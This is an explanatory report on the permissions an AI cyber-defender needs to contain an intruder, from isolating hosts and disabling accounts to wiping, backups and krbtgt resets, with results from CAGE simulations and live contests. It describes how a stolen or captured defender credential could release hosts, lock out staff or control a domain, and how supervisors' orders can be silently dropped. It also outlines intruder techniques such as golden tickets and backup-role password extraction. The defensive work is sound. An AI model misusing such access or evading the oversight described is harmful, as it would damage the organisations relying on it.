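An intruder on an isolated host may be able to end its isolation. On Linux, Defender's isolation stops when an administrator adds or changes an iptables rule, so an intruder with administrator rights could end it without a credential for the EDR service. The AI defender would need to check that the host was still isolated, and might need a firewall or switch to keep it that way.

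### The right of release

Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Elastic each use the same permission for isolating a host and releasing it. An intruder who steals the AI defender's credential could release every host that the defender has isolated. In CrowdStrike's product, the intruder could then hide those hosts so that their later activity raised no alerts.

Programs already release hosts from isolation routinely. In Prinos and Brush's laboratory, Microsoft's automatic responses isolated machines, contained accounts and stopped the test attacker so effectively that several consecutive attacks produced almost no results. The researchers added a cleanup stage that released the isolated machines after each experiment. An intruder with the right credential could use a similar program to release hosts during a real attack.

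An AI defender that can release hosts can correct a mistaken isolation in seconds, whereas an employee who has to wait for an analyst may lose a day's work. The case for letting it release a host is weaker when an intruder did control that host, because isolation does not clean it. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) adds isolation to a simulated network and models the intruder's session as surviving isolation and resuming once the defender reconnects the host. Releasing a compromised host safely therefore requires evidence that somebody has cleaned or rebuilt it, which takes longer to gather than the evidence for isolating it.

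The vendors combine the rights to isolate and release a host in one permission, so the customer has to separate them. The small service that enforces the exclusion list could also forward requests to isolate and reject requests to release, leaving release to an analyst with a different account. A time limit on isolation, such as the one in Microsoft's automatic system, reduces the harm from a mistake without giving the AI defender the right to release. But an intruder can wait for the limit to expire, so somebody has to examine the host before then.

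### Isolating the laptop and the file server

At the example firm, the intruder has used the stolen service account to move from the laptop to the file server. Suppose both machines run Defender's sensor and the AI defender has its own token with the Machine.Isolate permission. The defender isolates the laptop and then the file server.

| | Laptop | File server, full isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Token with Machine.Isolate | The same token |
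| Details in the request | The laptop's identifier, a comment and the type "Full" | The server's identifier, a comment and the type "Full" |
| Administrator password | None | None |
| What the intruder loses | Control of the laptop from outside, and the route from it to the file server | The route from the server to the domain controllers and every other host |
| What the firm loses | One employee's email, web access and shared files | Everyone's access to the shared files, the server's backups and any other service it provides |
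| What continues | Programs on the laptop, including the intruder's, and its telemetry | Programs on the server, including the intruder's, and its telemetry |

The two requests differ only in the identifier, but the first interrupts one person and the second may interrupt 400. If the file server also runs Hyper-V and hosts three of the firm's other servers, the second request cuts those off too. The permission check treats both requests the same unless the firm has built the difference into device groups or its own service.

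The firm could reduce the interruption with selective isolation, which blocks all of a host's traffic except connections that match rules written in advance. According to Microsoft's *Isolation exclusions*, a rule can specify a program or service, a remote address and a traffic direction. For example, the firm might let the backup server connect to the file server so that backups continue. Writing the rule requires permission to manage security settings, but applying selective isolation requires only Machine.Isolate. A person can therefore decide beforehand which connections to keep, and the AI defender can decide when to block the rest.

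Keeping the shared files available is harder. A rule that admitted connections from all the laptops would also admit any other laptop the intruder controlled. The rules apply to every host under selective isolation, so an isolated laptop would accept those connections too. A rule that leaves out the remote address allows all addresses. Microsoft applies a changed rule only to hosts isolated after the change. If the firm isolated the server before writing the rule, it would have to release the server and isolate it again, which would briefly reconnect the intruder.

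If the servers and domain controllers are on different network segments, a firewall rule could instead block remote-administration traffic from the file server to the domain controllers. Employees would keep access to their files, and the server could still check their passwords. However, the intruder would still control the server, including its documents and its connections to the laptops. Neither isolation nor the firewall rule changes the service account's password, which the intruder can still use from any other host that accepts it.

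## Disabling accounts and rebuilding machines

Isolating the laptop and the file server doesn't stop the intruder from using the stolen service account elsewhere. To prevent that, the AI defender has to change the account itself, which requires access to the directory. Removing the intruder from the two machines requires further access, and some of the steps permanently destroy data.

The table lists these responses in roughly rising order of privilege. The permission names are Microsoft's.

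| Response | Narrowest permission that suffices | Can it cover only some accounts or hosts? | How to undo it | Harm if misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End cloud sessions | User.RevokeSessions.All | Not with this permission | The user signs in again | Repeated interruptions for all staff |
| Disable an account | Cloud: User.EnableDisableAccount.All with User.Read.All. Active Directory: the right to change one field of the account | Yes in Active Directory. In the cloud, through a role over a subset of accounts | Enable the account | Staff locked out, programs stopped |
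| Reset a password | The reset right on the account, or a password permission in the cloud | As for disabling | Set another password | Takeover of every account covered |
| Stop a program or delete a file | A stop-and-quarantine action if the product has one, otherwise the right to run scripts | Yes, by device group | Restart the program, or recover the file from quarantine or backup | Stopped services and lost files. With scripts, anything on the host |
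| Patch a host or change its settings | The right to install approved updates on a group of hosts | Yes | Remove the update, if the host still starts | An outage or weaker security on every host covered |
| Reimage a host (wipe it and reinstall its software) | The right to wipe a group of hosts | Yes | None, except from backups | Loss of all data on the hosts |
| Restore from backup | The right to restore to a new location | Yes, if the backup product allows it | Delete the restored copy. An overwrite has no undo without a copy of the newer data | Overwritten data, and lost backups if the right includes deletion |
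| Reset the domain's ticket key | Domain administrator | No | None | Failed logins and services across the domain |

### Sessions, accounts and passwords

When someone signs in to a Microsoft cloud service, the service issues a short-lived access token and a refresh token, which an application can exchange for new access tokens without asking for the password again. Ending a user's sessions cancels the refresh tokens and the cookies in the user's browser. Microsoft says this may take a few minutes. If the sessions were ended by mistake, the user only has to sign in again. An intruder who knows the password can also sign in again, so ending sessions is enough by itself only against an intruder who copied a token.

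Disabling an account blocks new sign-ins until somebody enables it again, but leaves the user's documents and email in place. Office 365 for IT Pros (2025) dates the permission to disable accounts in Microsoft's cloud to February 2023, and describes a December 2024 update that removed one reason for pairing it with a much broader permission.

A program with only this permission can't disable privileged administrators. According to Microsoft's *Update user*, the program must also hold an administrator role to do that. Microsoft explains that only two roles, Privileged Authentication Administrator and Global Administrator, can disable a Global Administrator. Without such a role, a captured AI defender couldn't lock out the people who would have to remove it, but it also couldn't stop an intruder who had stolen a Global Administrator's account.

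Disabling an account doesn't immediately end its existing access. Expel's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, a setup guide from a company that runs SOCs for others, warns that a disabled cloud user can reach some resources for up to 90 minutes, until the access token expires. On-premises accounts such as the stolen service account can keep their access for longer. Microsoft offers session revocation for Entra ID and Okta, another company's identity service, but not for Active Directory. A Windows domain issues tickets that last ten hours by default, and a server may accept a ticket the intruder obtained before the defender disabled the account. The laptop and file server therefore have to stay isolated for some time after the account is disabled.

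Disabling a service account also stops the program that uses it. If the example firm's stock-control program uses the stolen account to save reports on the file server, disabling the account blocks the intruder but also prevents the program from saving those reports.

The right to reset an employee's password is more dangerous than the right to disable the account, because whoever sets the new password can log in as that employee. Microsoft's directory protection product, Defender for Identity, can instead force an Active Directory user to choose a new password at the next sign-in. Microsoft says this prevents further use of the stolen password, but unless somebody also replaces the old password, the intruder may sign in first and choose the new one. A program with its own account, such as stock control, can't choose a new password at all. For containment, an AI defender rarely needs more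 than the right to disable accounts.

An administrator can delegate that right over an organisational unit, which is a folder of accounts within Active Directory. Microsoft lists the permissions required. To disable users, the defender's account needs to read and write one field, userAccountControl. To force a password change, it needs the right to reset passwords and to write a second field. Write access to userAccountControl also lets the defender re-enable accounts and change settings such as whether a password expires. The security blog jeffreyappel.nl advises against delegating these rights at the root of the domain, where they would extend to sensitive accounts. The example firm could put its employees in one unit and its service accounts in another, delegate the right to disable accounts in both, and keep its domain administrators elsewhere.

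Vendors are also letting a single command disable more accounts. Microsoft (2026) began rolling out a change in October that lets a security team disable all of a person's linked accounts from one workflow, including accounts in Active Directory, Entra ID and Okta. This prevents an intruder from switching to another of the same employee's accounts. But one mistaken or malicious command can also lock a person out of systems that used to have separate administrators.

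### The tiered model of administration

Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* divides administrators by what they manage, to keep an attacker with a stolen password from reaching the whole network. Tier 2 covers employees' workstations and tier 1 covers servers. Tier 0 covers the domain controllers, the accounts that administer the directory, and everything else that can control them directly or indirectly.

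An administrator uses a different account in each tier, so an intruder who steals a workstation administrator's credential from a laptop can't use it to administer a server or a domain controller. Loder (2017), a Microsoft engineer, notes in *Securing Privileged Access for the AD Admin* that a directory administrator may need four accounts, one for ordinary work and one for each tier. Loder accepts three as a minimum, because people don't follow rules that are too burdensome.

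Deciding what belongs in tier 0 is difficult. SpecterOps' *What is Tier Zero* (2023) bases the decision on the clean source principle, which requires everything a system depends on to be at least as secure as the system itself. If A controls B and B controls C, then A also controls C. So if a firm runs its domain controllers as virtual machines, the people who manage the virtual machine platform or its storage are in tier 0. Loder adds any log collector, antivirus program or configuration tool that runs with full system rights on a domain controller and takes instructions from a console. By that test, some organisations have no lower tiers, because nearly everything can control the domain controllers.

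Loder also describes a powerful system that arguably stays outside tier 0, an identity management system that creates and changes employees' accounts. It holds only delegated rights over certain organisational units and has no directory administrator's account. An intruder who captures it can ruin the data about users in those units, but the directory's administrators remain in control and can recover much more easily. An AI defender with a delegated right to disable accounts would be in the same position. If an intruder used it to lock out all 400 employees of the example firm, a domain administrator could still log in and enable their accounts.

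Microsoft has since replaced the tiers with a broader model that also covers cloud services. In *Design an enterprise access architecture*, tier 0 becomes the control plane, which includes identity systems and the network controls that enforce access. A management plane contains the tools that configure and operate other systems. The model requires the same policies for AI agents as for people and programs, whether the agents act for a user or autonomously. An AI defender can hold power in both planes, because it may disable accounts through the directory and run scripts through an EDR console.

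### Full system rights on a domain controller

Many Windows services run as LocalSystem, a built-in account with unrestricted access to its own host. A domain controller stores the directory, so LocalSystem on that machine also has unrestricted access to the directory. Microsoft's *Using the LocalSystem Account as a Service Logon Account* warns that a bug in a service running this way on a domain controller, or an attack on it, can damage the entire enterprise network. A tool that can run any command as LocalSystem on a domain controller can create a domain administrator, copy every user's password data or delete accounts. It has this authority even if its role is labeled "responder" in the console and it is meant only to disable stolen accounts.

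Defender for Identity works this way by default. When an authorised person orders it to disable an account, the sensor on the domain controller does so as LocalSystem. The person needs only a role with the "Response (manage)" permission. An AI defender with that role could therefore order a few specific actions without being able to run commands on the domain controller. As with host isolation, the narrow role doesn't protect against an intruder who takes over the service behind it.

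Version 2 of Microsoft's sensor, which carries out the order, lets customers replace LocalSystem with a dedicated account that holds only delegated rights, perhaps over a single organisational unit. Windows manages the account's password, so nobody has to know it. The account is still another credential to protect, and Microsoft warns against also using it on servers other than domain controllers, because an intruder on such a server could retrieve the password. Microsoft recommends keeping the default, LocalSystem, and version 3 always uses it. Customers who move to version 3 can therefore no longer have the directory limit the sensor's rights.

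Expel's method for disabling on-premises accounts shows how much access a small task can require. When Expel's SOC decides that an account is compromised, its software uses Live Response, the remote shell in Microsoft's EDR product, to run a script on one of the customer's domain controllers. The software then disables the cloud copy of the account and ends its sessions. A customer that sets up its own application for this must grant eight permissions. Three cover machines, including the rights to open Live Response sessions and manage the script library. The customer must also allow Live Response to run unsigned scripts, which have no digital signature to prove who wrote them.

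Expel uses this access only for the actions that the customer has chosen, and it doesn't disable administrators' accounts or any others that the customer has excluded. The domain controller doesn't enforce these limits, though, so somebody who stole the application's credential could send a different script. An AI defender built on the same channel would effectively have authority over the whole domain, even though its only assigned task was to disable accounts.

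A Microsoft feature in public preview lets customers close that channel on the most sensitive machines. They choose which remote responses the EDR product will accept on domain controllers and other tier 0 systems, and nobody can change the choice after deployment. *New Selective Response Actions Improve Safer Device Onboarding in Microsoft Defender* lists groups of actions that include basic responses such as antivirus scans, advanced responses such as isolation, and Live Response. The example firm could let its AI defender scan and isolate a domain controller but not run scripts on it. Expel's method would then stop working there, so the firm would need another way to disable on-premises accounts, such as Defender for Identity or a small service with delegated rights.

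### Programs, files and patches

Expel uses the same script channel to stop malicious programs and delete files. Microsoft divides Live Response commands into basic and advanced, and counts running a script from the library as advanced. A dedicated action that stops a named program and quarantines its file is narrower than either set of commands, and someone can recover the file if the defender was wrong.

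Waiting to stop a malicious program usually does little harm once the host is isolated. The hidden program on the employee's laptop can no longer contact its operator, and stopping it erases whatever it held in memory, which may include evidence. An AI defender has more reason to immediately stop a program that is encrypting or deleting files, because isolation doesn't prevent damage to the host's own disk.

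Patching removes the flaw that let an intruder in. Changing a setting, such as switching off an exposed service, can do the same. Both normally go through management software that reaches many machines. An organisation can limit the AI defender to installing updates that the software's maker has published and an administrator has approved. Letting it distribute any program or script would amount to giving it administrator rights on every host covered. Even an approved patch can stop a machine from starting, so administrators commonly try it on a few hosts first. A change to a rule that applies to every host in the domain belongs in tier 0, however minor the setting.

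### Reimaging and the wipe command

An intruder who planted one malicious file may have hidden others, so reimaging the host is often safer than deleting the file. An organisation can reimage a laptop remotely with management software such as Microsoft Intune, whose wipe command also protects data on lost devices. At the example firm, the employee would lose any documents stored only on the laptop.

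In March 2026 an intruder used that command against Stryker, a US medical technology company. The intruder took over an administrator account, created a new Global Administrator and wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours, according to Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, relaying a BleepingComputer report. The intruder needed no malware because the management software could already erase the machines. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attack briefly disabled Stryker's electronic ordering systems and that Britain's National Health Service set up an interim system for orders.

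CISA (2026) responded by urging organisations to restrict the actions a management role can take and the users and devices it can reach. It also recommended that a second administrator approve sensitive actions such as wiping. An AI defender could, for example, be allowed to request the wiping of a single laptop it has already isolated, and a person would have to approve the request. The second approval protects less if an intruder can create administrators, as the intruder at Stryker did, because one of the new accounts might become the approver. The firm therefore also has to restrict who can appoint approvers.

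### Backup authority

Backup software has to copy every file, including files that most administrators can't open. Windows has a built-in group for this task, Backup Operators. Its members can back up and restore files "regardless of any permissions that protect those files", according to Microsoft's *Local and Domain Default Groups*, but can't change security settings. On a domain, Microsoft explains, the role extends to all domain controllers.

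Semperis, a company that sells protection for directories, considers the role equivalent to control of the domain. A member can copy the directory's database from a domain controller and extract every account's password data. The result is the same as with DCSync, but defenders who watch for unusual requests between domain controllers may miss the copying because it involves no such request. The right to restore files is also dangerous because it lets a member write to the disk and replace a protected program on the domain controller with one of their own.

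Restoring a machine from backup can also destroy data, even if no intruder interferes. If an AI defender restores the file server from Sunday's backup on Wednesday, it overwrites three days of work unless somebody has saved a copy first. If it picks a backup made after the break-in, it also restores the intruder's hidden programs. Backup products often let the administrators who can restore machines also delete old backups or shorten how long the product keeps them. An intruder with that right can delete the backups before starting the ransomware. Losing the domain controllers' backups is especially serious because the firm needs a known good one to recover from a takeover.

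The firm can grant these powers separately if the backup product supports it. It could let the AI defender read the list of backups and restore one to an empty machine on a closed network, where the AI can look for traces of the intruder. A person would have to approve any restore that overwrites a live system. The firm could also set the storage to block anyone from deleting a backup before a fixed date. Even a test restore needs care when the backup is of a domain controller, because the copy is as sensitive as the original. In that case, a separate service could report on the copy's condition, so the AI would not need access to the copy.

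### Resetting the domain's ticket key

After checking a user's password, a domain controller issues a ticket protected with the key of an account called krbtgt. An intruder who has copied this key can forge tickets for any user, including administrators. Defenders call these forgeries golden tickets, and changing users' passwords doesn't stop them.

The firm has to change the key twice to make the forged tickets useless. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) explains that the account stores its last two passwords, so the stolen one still works after a single reset. CISA recommends waiting at least ten hours before the second reset, so that the first can reach every domain controller, and longer if the organisation's tickets last longer than the default. Microsoft provides a script that checks whether all writable domain controllers have received the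 new key.

A quick second reset cancels all existing tickets at once, genuine and forged. FRSecure's *KRBTGT Password Reset Guide* advises against ever doing this, because administrators may have to restart application servers to restore logins, which takes time and can destroy evidence. The slower procedure leaves forged tickets usable for at least ten more hours, so the choice depends on whether the intruder still has a route into the network. Microsoft places the reset in the recovery phase, after defenders have closed every back door. If they reset the key too early, an intruder who still controls a domain controller can copy the new one.

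However narrowly this action is delegated, it affects every account in the domain, because they all depend on the key. There is also little reason to delegate it to an AI, since the recommended procedure includes a ten-hour wait, which is long enough to find an administrator.

### Where containment ends at the example firm

The intruder tries to log in to a domain controller from the file server, using the stolen service account. The attempt fails because the account has no rights there. The AI defender isolates the laptop and the file server, and uses its delegated right to disable the service account. It then searches the sign-in logs for other accounts the intruder may have used from either machine, and disables those too. It does all this without an administrator's password or the ability to run commands on a domain controller.

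Containment is complete when the intruder has no working account, session or host left. It is hard to be certain of this because some hosts have no sensor and old tickets may remain valid for hours, so recovery begins once the defenders have good evidence of containment. After that, a delay mostly prolongs the outage rather than letting the intruder take over more of the network. Staff reimage the laptop, check and restore the file server, give the service account a new password and update the stock-control program to use it. If staff can't tell from the logs whether the intruder copied data from a domain controller, they also reset the ticket key.

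The firm doesn't need an AI to take any of these recovery steps alone. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that AI can start automated recovery and check restored systems against a known baseline, but wants human approval for destructive or irreversible changes such as restoring a system or rolling back data. An AI could plan the order of the rebuild and prepare every step, and an administrator could approve each one in minutes, which adds little to work that lasts days. Patching is a partial exception. If an intruder is exploiting the same flaw on one host after another, a patch also helps contain the attack, and the firm could lose more machines while waiting for approval. Blocking the vulnerable service at the firewall would often hold off the intruder until an administrator can approve the patch, with less risk than patching immediately.

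The case for giving the AI defender more authority is stronger if the intruder reaches a domain controller before containment is complete and logs in with a stolen domain administrator's account. The AI's delegated rights don't cover that account, and CISA's *Disable On-Premise Active Directory (AD) Accounts with Privileged Roles in Entra ID* notes that the commands for disabling it require administrator permissions. If no administrator is awake, the intruder may have time to encrypt the network. The firm could let the AI order Defender for Identity to disable domain administrators' accounts, without giving the AI a general right to run commands. The firm would then need an emergency administrator account that the AI can't disable, with a password that staff keep offline, so that a mistaken or malicious order couldn't lock everybody out of the directory.

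## What competitions and test ranges show about access

The example firm's defender used a few narrow rights to contain an intruder, but the firm is invented. Contests and test ranges set defenders against simulated or real attacks and score the outcome. What a score shows about access depends on which rights the organisers grant and whether they penalise a defender for using those rights or for holding more than it needs.

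### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven machines attacked each other and defended themselves without human help. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) describes the venue as a purpose-built network with no outside connection, where the machines scanned hosts and deployed patches.

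Each machine defended its own copies of the same flawed programs. It could send repaired programs and filter rules for blocking hostile traffic to the organisers' server. The server installed them, so the machine needed no login on the host that ran the programs.

In each round, a program's score was its availability multiplied by a security factor and by a third factor that rewarded attacks on rivals. Availability fell if a repaired program malfunctioned, slowed down or used much more memory. The security factor was 2 if no rival broke in during the round and 1 otherwise. Installing a replacement took the program offline for a round, so its score for that round was zero.

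This made patching risky. Suppose a rival breaks into an otherwise healthy program in every round. Over *n* rounds, the unpatched program earns *n* times its availability score. With a perfect patch, it earns nothing in the first round and twice its availability score in each later one, for a total of 2(*n* − 1) times that score. Patching therefore scores higher only if the break-ins would have continued for more than two rounds. If no rival had found the flaw, patching lost a round's points for no gain.

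Permission to replace one program was enough to repair it or take it out of service. The contest provides less evidence about containment, because it had no employee accounts to disable and no intruder moving from laptop to server.

### One defender for thirteen hosts

Simulated networks come closer to that problem. Much of the research uses CybORG, a simulator in which programs learn to attack or defend a network. The Technical Cooperation Program, through which Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share defence research, built its CAGE Challenges on CybORG. Entrants usually train their defenders by reinforcement learning, in which the defender tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty after each step, and gradually learns to favour the actions that lead to higher totals.

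In CAGE 2, a single defender protects a network of 13 hosts. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, list five user machines, three enterprise hosts, an isolated host for the defender and four operational hosts, including the server that the attacker wants to disrupt. At each step the defender receives 52 bits of information, four for each host, and picks one of 145 actions. Most of these combine a type of action with a host:

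- Analyse examines a host in detail.
- Decoy sets up a fake service to mislead the intruder.
- Remove evicts an intruder who has only an ordinary user's rights.
- Restore returns a host to a known clean state, which evicts any intruder but interrupts the host's work.

The defender can also monitor the network or do nothing.

Together these actions amount to administrator rights on nearly the whole network. Restore is the only one that carries a penalty (1 point). The defender loses 0.1 points for each step an intruder has administrator rights on a user machine, and 1 point for each step on an enterprise host or the operational server. It loses 10 points when the intruder disrupts that server.

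In an example episode of five steps, the intruder starts with administrator rights on a user's laptop and breaks into an enterprise server in step 2, at first with only an ordinary user's rights. The table compares three defenders, assuming the intruder doesn't get back into the server after eviction.

| Step | Uses Remove | Uses Restore | Investigates first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder searches the network | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
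| 2. Intruder enters the server | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3. Defender responds | Remove: −0.1 | Restore: −1.1 | Analyse, while the intruder gains administrator rights: −1.1 |
| 4. | −0.1 | −0.1 | Restore: −1.1 |
| 5. | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

The weaker action gives the best result, but only if the defender uses it before the intruder gains administrator rights. All three defenders leave the intruder on the laptop, because restoring it would carry the same penalty as ten more steps of compromise. The penalty for Restore is the same for every host, but at the example firm, taking the file server out of service would do far more harm than reimaging a laptop.

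Successful entrants used Restore much more than they had to. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) analyses the defenders that finished first and third in CAGE 2. In roughly 65% to 70% of their uses of Restore, the intruder had only an ordinary user's rights, so Remove would have worked just as well without the penalty. The winning defender used Remove for about 56% of its actions, but almost always on hosts where it had no effect. Both defenders were permitted to use Remove, the milder action, but failed to use it on the right hosts. They still needed Restore for some cases, since Remove does nothing against an intruder with administrator rights.

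How much a defender relies on its strongest permission also depends on what its training rewards. In a faster version of CAGE 2, Bates and colleagues trained 25 defenders with the standard penalties and 25 with a much simpler reward, which gave one point for each step in which no host was compromised and the intruder was still confined to the user machines. They tested the defenders in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

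| Average per episode | Standard penalties | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restores of user machines | 16.3 | 62.9 |
| Restores of enterprise hosts | 57.4 | 3.0 |
| Restores of the operational server | 11.9 | 0.4 |
| Times the intruder held administrator rights on enterprise hosts | 21.8 | 1.3 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Both groups of defenders had the same permissions. Those with the simple reward rarely restored a server because they stopped most intruders at the user machines, which suggests that broad power over user machines can replace much of the power over servers. It can't replace all of it, because these defenders also let the intruder disrupt the operational server about nine times as often as the other group. They restored user machines in 63 of every 100 steps, which few real organisations would tolerate, but the simple reward has no penalty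 for interrupting people's work.

### Five defenders with a zone each

CAGE 4 divides the network among several defenders and counts the interruptions. Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe its four connected networks in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*. The networks are split into security zones, and each zone has 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines. Four of the five defenders protect one zone each, and the fifth protects the three headquarters zones. The contractor's network, where the intruder starts, has no defender. A defender can analyse, remove, restore, set decoys, and block or allow traffic between zones. It can see only its own part of the network and can send the other defenders one byte per step.

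The team of defenders loses points whenever a simulated user can't work or reach a service, whether the intruder or a defender caused the failure. The loss depends on the zone and the time. Suppose a defender spends five steps restoring a machine in one of the operational zones, and the machine's user tries and fails to work twice during that time. The team loses 2 points for those failures in the first phase of the episode, but 20 points while that zone is carrying out its mission. Using the same permission can therefore be ten times as harmful at one time as at another, and a fixed list of permitted actions can't account for that difference.

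This layout resembles the divided authority that an organisation might want, since whoever captured one defender would control only part of the network. CAGE 4 doesn't test that benefit because the simulated intruder can't take over a defender or steal its credentials, though it can scan, break in, gain administrator rights, disrupt services, detect decoys and withdraw. The simulator also grants every permission without a login, a password or an administrator's approval. A defender can lose points for using a permission badly, but not for holding one that an intruder could steal. Every team has the same five defenders, so the scores also can't show how much protection a network loses by dividing control among them instead of having one defender that sees and controls everything.

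Messages between defenders become important when none of them sees the whole network. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), defenders used one-byte messages to report suspicious activity from other zones, the severity of any compromise and whether the sender was busy. The language-model defender removed suspected intruders or blocked traffic after other defenders reported a compromise. It sometimes misread the messages, for example by attributing a report to the wrong defender. A defender that acted on such a mistake could block a healthy zone.

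Castro and colleagues also compared a team of five language-model defenders with a team of five trained by reinforcement learning. Each test ran for two 500-step episodes, against attackers with different priorities. The reinforcement-learning team lost an average of 493 points, while the language-model team lost 2,547, and it chose its actions about 104 times as fast as the language-model team did. The language-model team used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that is far weaker than current ones, and was given no information about how the simulator kept score.

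The language model's losses didn't come from a lack of permissions. In a separate test with a stronger model, o3-mini, the defender set many decoys and avoided Restore. Castro and colleagues suspect their instructions caused this, because the instructions described how Restore and traffic blocking could interrupt users. Wording can make an AI less likely to use a permission it needs. The AI still has that permission, though, so the wording offers no protection if somebody else gains control of it.

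### What a CAGE 4 score measures

A CAGE 4 score includes a penalty for any use of Restore. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (November 2026), Rice, Park and Kwasinski audited the benchmark by rerunning its two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. They closely reproduced the published scores, at −191 for KEEP and −131 for H-MARL, and then traced where the points were lost.

The simulator deducts one point for each Restore, on top of the penalties for users' lost work. The challenge's published reward tables omit this deduction. It made up 41.4% of KEEP's losses and about 40 of the 51 points that separated KEEP from H-MARL in a direct comparison. H-MARL therefore led mostly because it ordered fewer Restores. The simulator's designers chose the size of the deduction, and a different choice could have narrowed or widened the gap even if both defenders had behaved the same way.

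Rice and colleagues also found that an order doesn't always lead to an action. If a defender is still busy with one action, the simulator discards the next order without reporting an error, but still deducts a point if that order was a Restore. KEEP and H-MARL avoid the problem by checking whether they are busy. When the team switched off that check, KEEP lost about 100 more points per episode and H-MARL lost 146 more. H-MARL carried out the same actions as before and lost the extra points only because the simulator penalized it for Restores that never happened.

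The discarded orders matter even more when a supervisor can overrule a defender, because that authority is worth much less if the software can drop orders unnoticed. The team wrote a simple supervising program that could see every compromised host and order the defenders to restore it. Against an attacker that concentrated on disruption, only 60.5% of the supervisor's orders to KEEP and 35.8% of its orders to H-MARL took effect. When the supervisor waited until the defender was free, about 99% took effect, which improved KEEP's score by 173 points and H-MARL's by 316.

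Against the standard attacker, even the patient supervisor added little. It improved KEEP's score by 12.5 points, with a margin of error almost as large as the gain, and H-MARL's by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The scoring penalty for using Restore offset some of the benefit. Without that penalty, the gains were 37.5 points for KEEP and 28.7 for H-MARL. This supervisor had perfect knowledge of the network, which no human supervisor has.

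Small differences in CAGE 4 scores mean little because the challenge's evaluation script fixes the random events in the network but not the defender's own random choices. Two runs of the same defender over the same 100 episodes differed by up to 14.9 points, while fewer than 5 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard. The roughly 2,000-point gap between the two teams that Castro and colleagues compared is far too large to come from this randomness, even with only two episodes per test.

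Simulators are popular because nobody can train a defender by letting intruders attack a working company's network. Rice and colleagues know of no deployed defender that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Evidence on the permissions of commercial tools has to come from tests of those tools.

### A short list of settings in Microsoft Defender

Prinos and Brush ran such a test in the eight-host laboratory with the telemetry gaps described earlier. The network had three domain controllers, three other servers, a workstation and a Linux machine. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing product from Horizon3.ai, where Prinos and Brush work. The two AI defenders were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a much smaller security model from Cisco.

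Neither AI could isolate a host, disable an account or run a command. Each could choose only from a catalogue of 26 Microsoft Defender policies, such as a rule against stealing passwords from memory. It could set a policy to block, only log or do nothing, where the policy allowed it. A separate program checked every proposal before installing it:

- **Cost.** Each change used part of a budget of 0.66 per round. Switching a policy directly from off to block cost 0.33, so an AI could make at most two such changes in a round. Moving from log-only to block cost 0.20, and switching a blocking policy off cost 0.02. The costs reflect the work of testing a policy before it can interrupt people.
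- **Expected effect.** The proposed set of policies could not increase the attacker's expected gain, by the program's own estimate.
- **Catalogue.** The program refused any policy that the AI had invented.

If a proposal failed, the checking program installed the next-best option that passed, or nothing. This is a working example of an AI that changes a domain controller's defences without holding a credential for the controller, because the checking program holds that access.

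The narrow permissions had no clear effect on the attacks. In six of the eight trials, the AIs arrived at the same three policies. Between the first and last attack of a trial, the share of attack events that Microsoft Defender prevented rose in three trials, fell in three and stayed the same in two. The password-theft rule fired mainly on ordinary Windows activity. A different catalogue of policies might have worked better, since the AIs used only a few of those available and couldn't respond to an intrusion while it was happening.

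Most of the blocking came from Microsoft's built-in automatic responses, which the two AIs couldn't control. The policies that Claude chose accounted for 1.8% of the blocks recorded in its trials, and those that the Cisco model chose accounted for 0.7%, with nearly all the rest coming from the automation. These percentages understate the policies' share because Microsoft limits how many of the policies' blocks are recorded each hour but doesn't limit records of the automation's blocks. In one trial where the automation was almost inactive, Claude's policies made five of the seven blocks.

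The built-in automation also behaved unpredictably. It made 111 blocks in one attack and 991 in another two days later, although nobody had changed the configuration. In nearly every case it contained only the first account the attacker had taken over and left alone the others the attacker used, including an administrator's. Programs could release isolated machines, but only a person in Microsoft's portal could release a contained user.

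A firm that lets its own AI defender change only a short list of settings may therefore already have a second, vendor-supplied autonomous defender with much more power. The test also can't show how the narrow AI would have done alone, because Prinos and Brush left the vendor's automation at its default level, which is full. They recommend reporting the two defenders' contributions side by side and switching off components in turn to see what each adds.

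### Root access in live contests

In contests where teams attack and defend at the same time, an AI defender often has complete control of the machine it protects. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a hacking-practice platform, for *Cybersecurity AI* (2025). Each match lasted 15 minutes and gave two teams identical vulnerable Linux machines. Each team had one attacking and one defending AI agent, both using Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent received the password for its own machine's root account, which has unlimited rights, while the attacking agent received only the address of the opponent's machine.

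The matches produced 46 results for defenders, which look much worse as the standard of success rises:

| Standard of success | Defenders that met it |
|---|---|
| Patched at least one flaw | 54.3% (25 of 46) |
| Also kept every service fully available | 23.9% (11 of 46) |
| Also had no intrusion | 15.2% (7 of 46) |

More than half of the defenders that patched a flaw failed to keep their services fully available. This measure is strict, since it counts services that failed briefly and recovered, as well as damage unrelated to the patch, such as a defender breaking the settings for remote logins. A defender allowed to edit only the vulnerable application could still have broken that application, but not remote logins. Attackers got into the opposing machine in 28.3% of cases, though keeping them out was partly luck, because some attackers never found a flaw to exploit.

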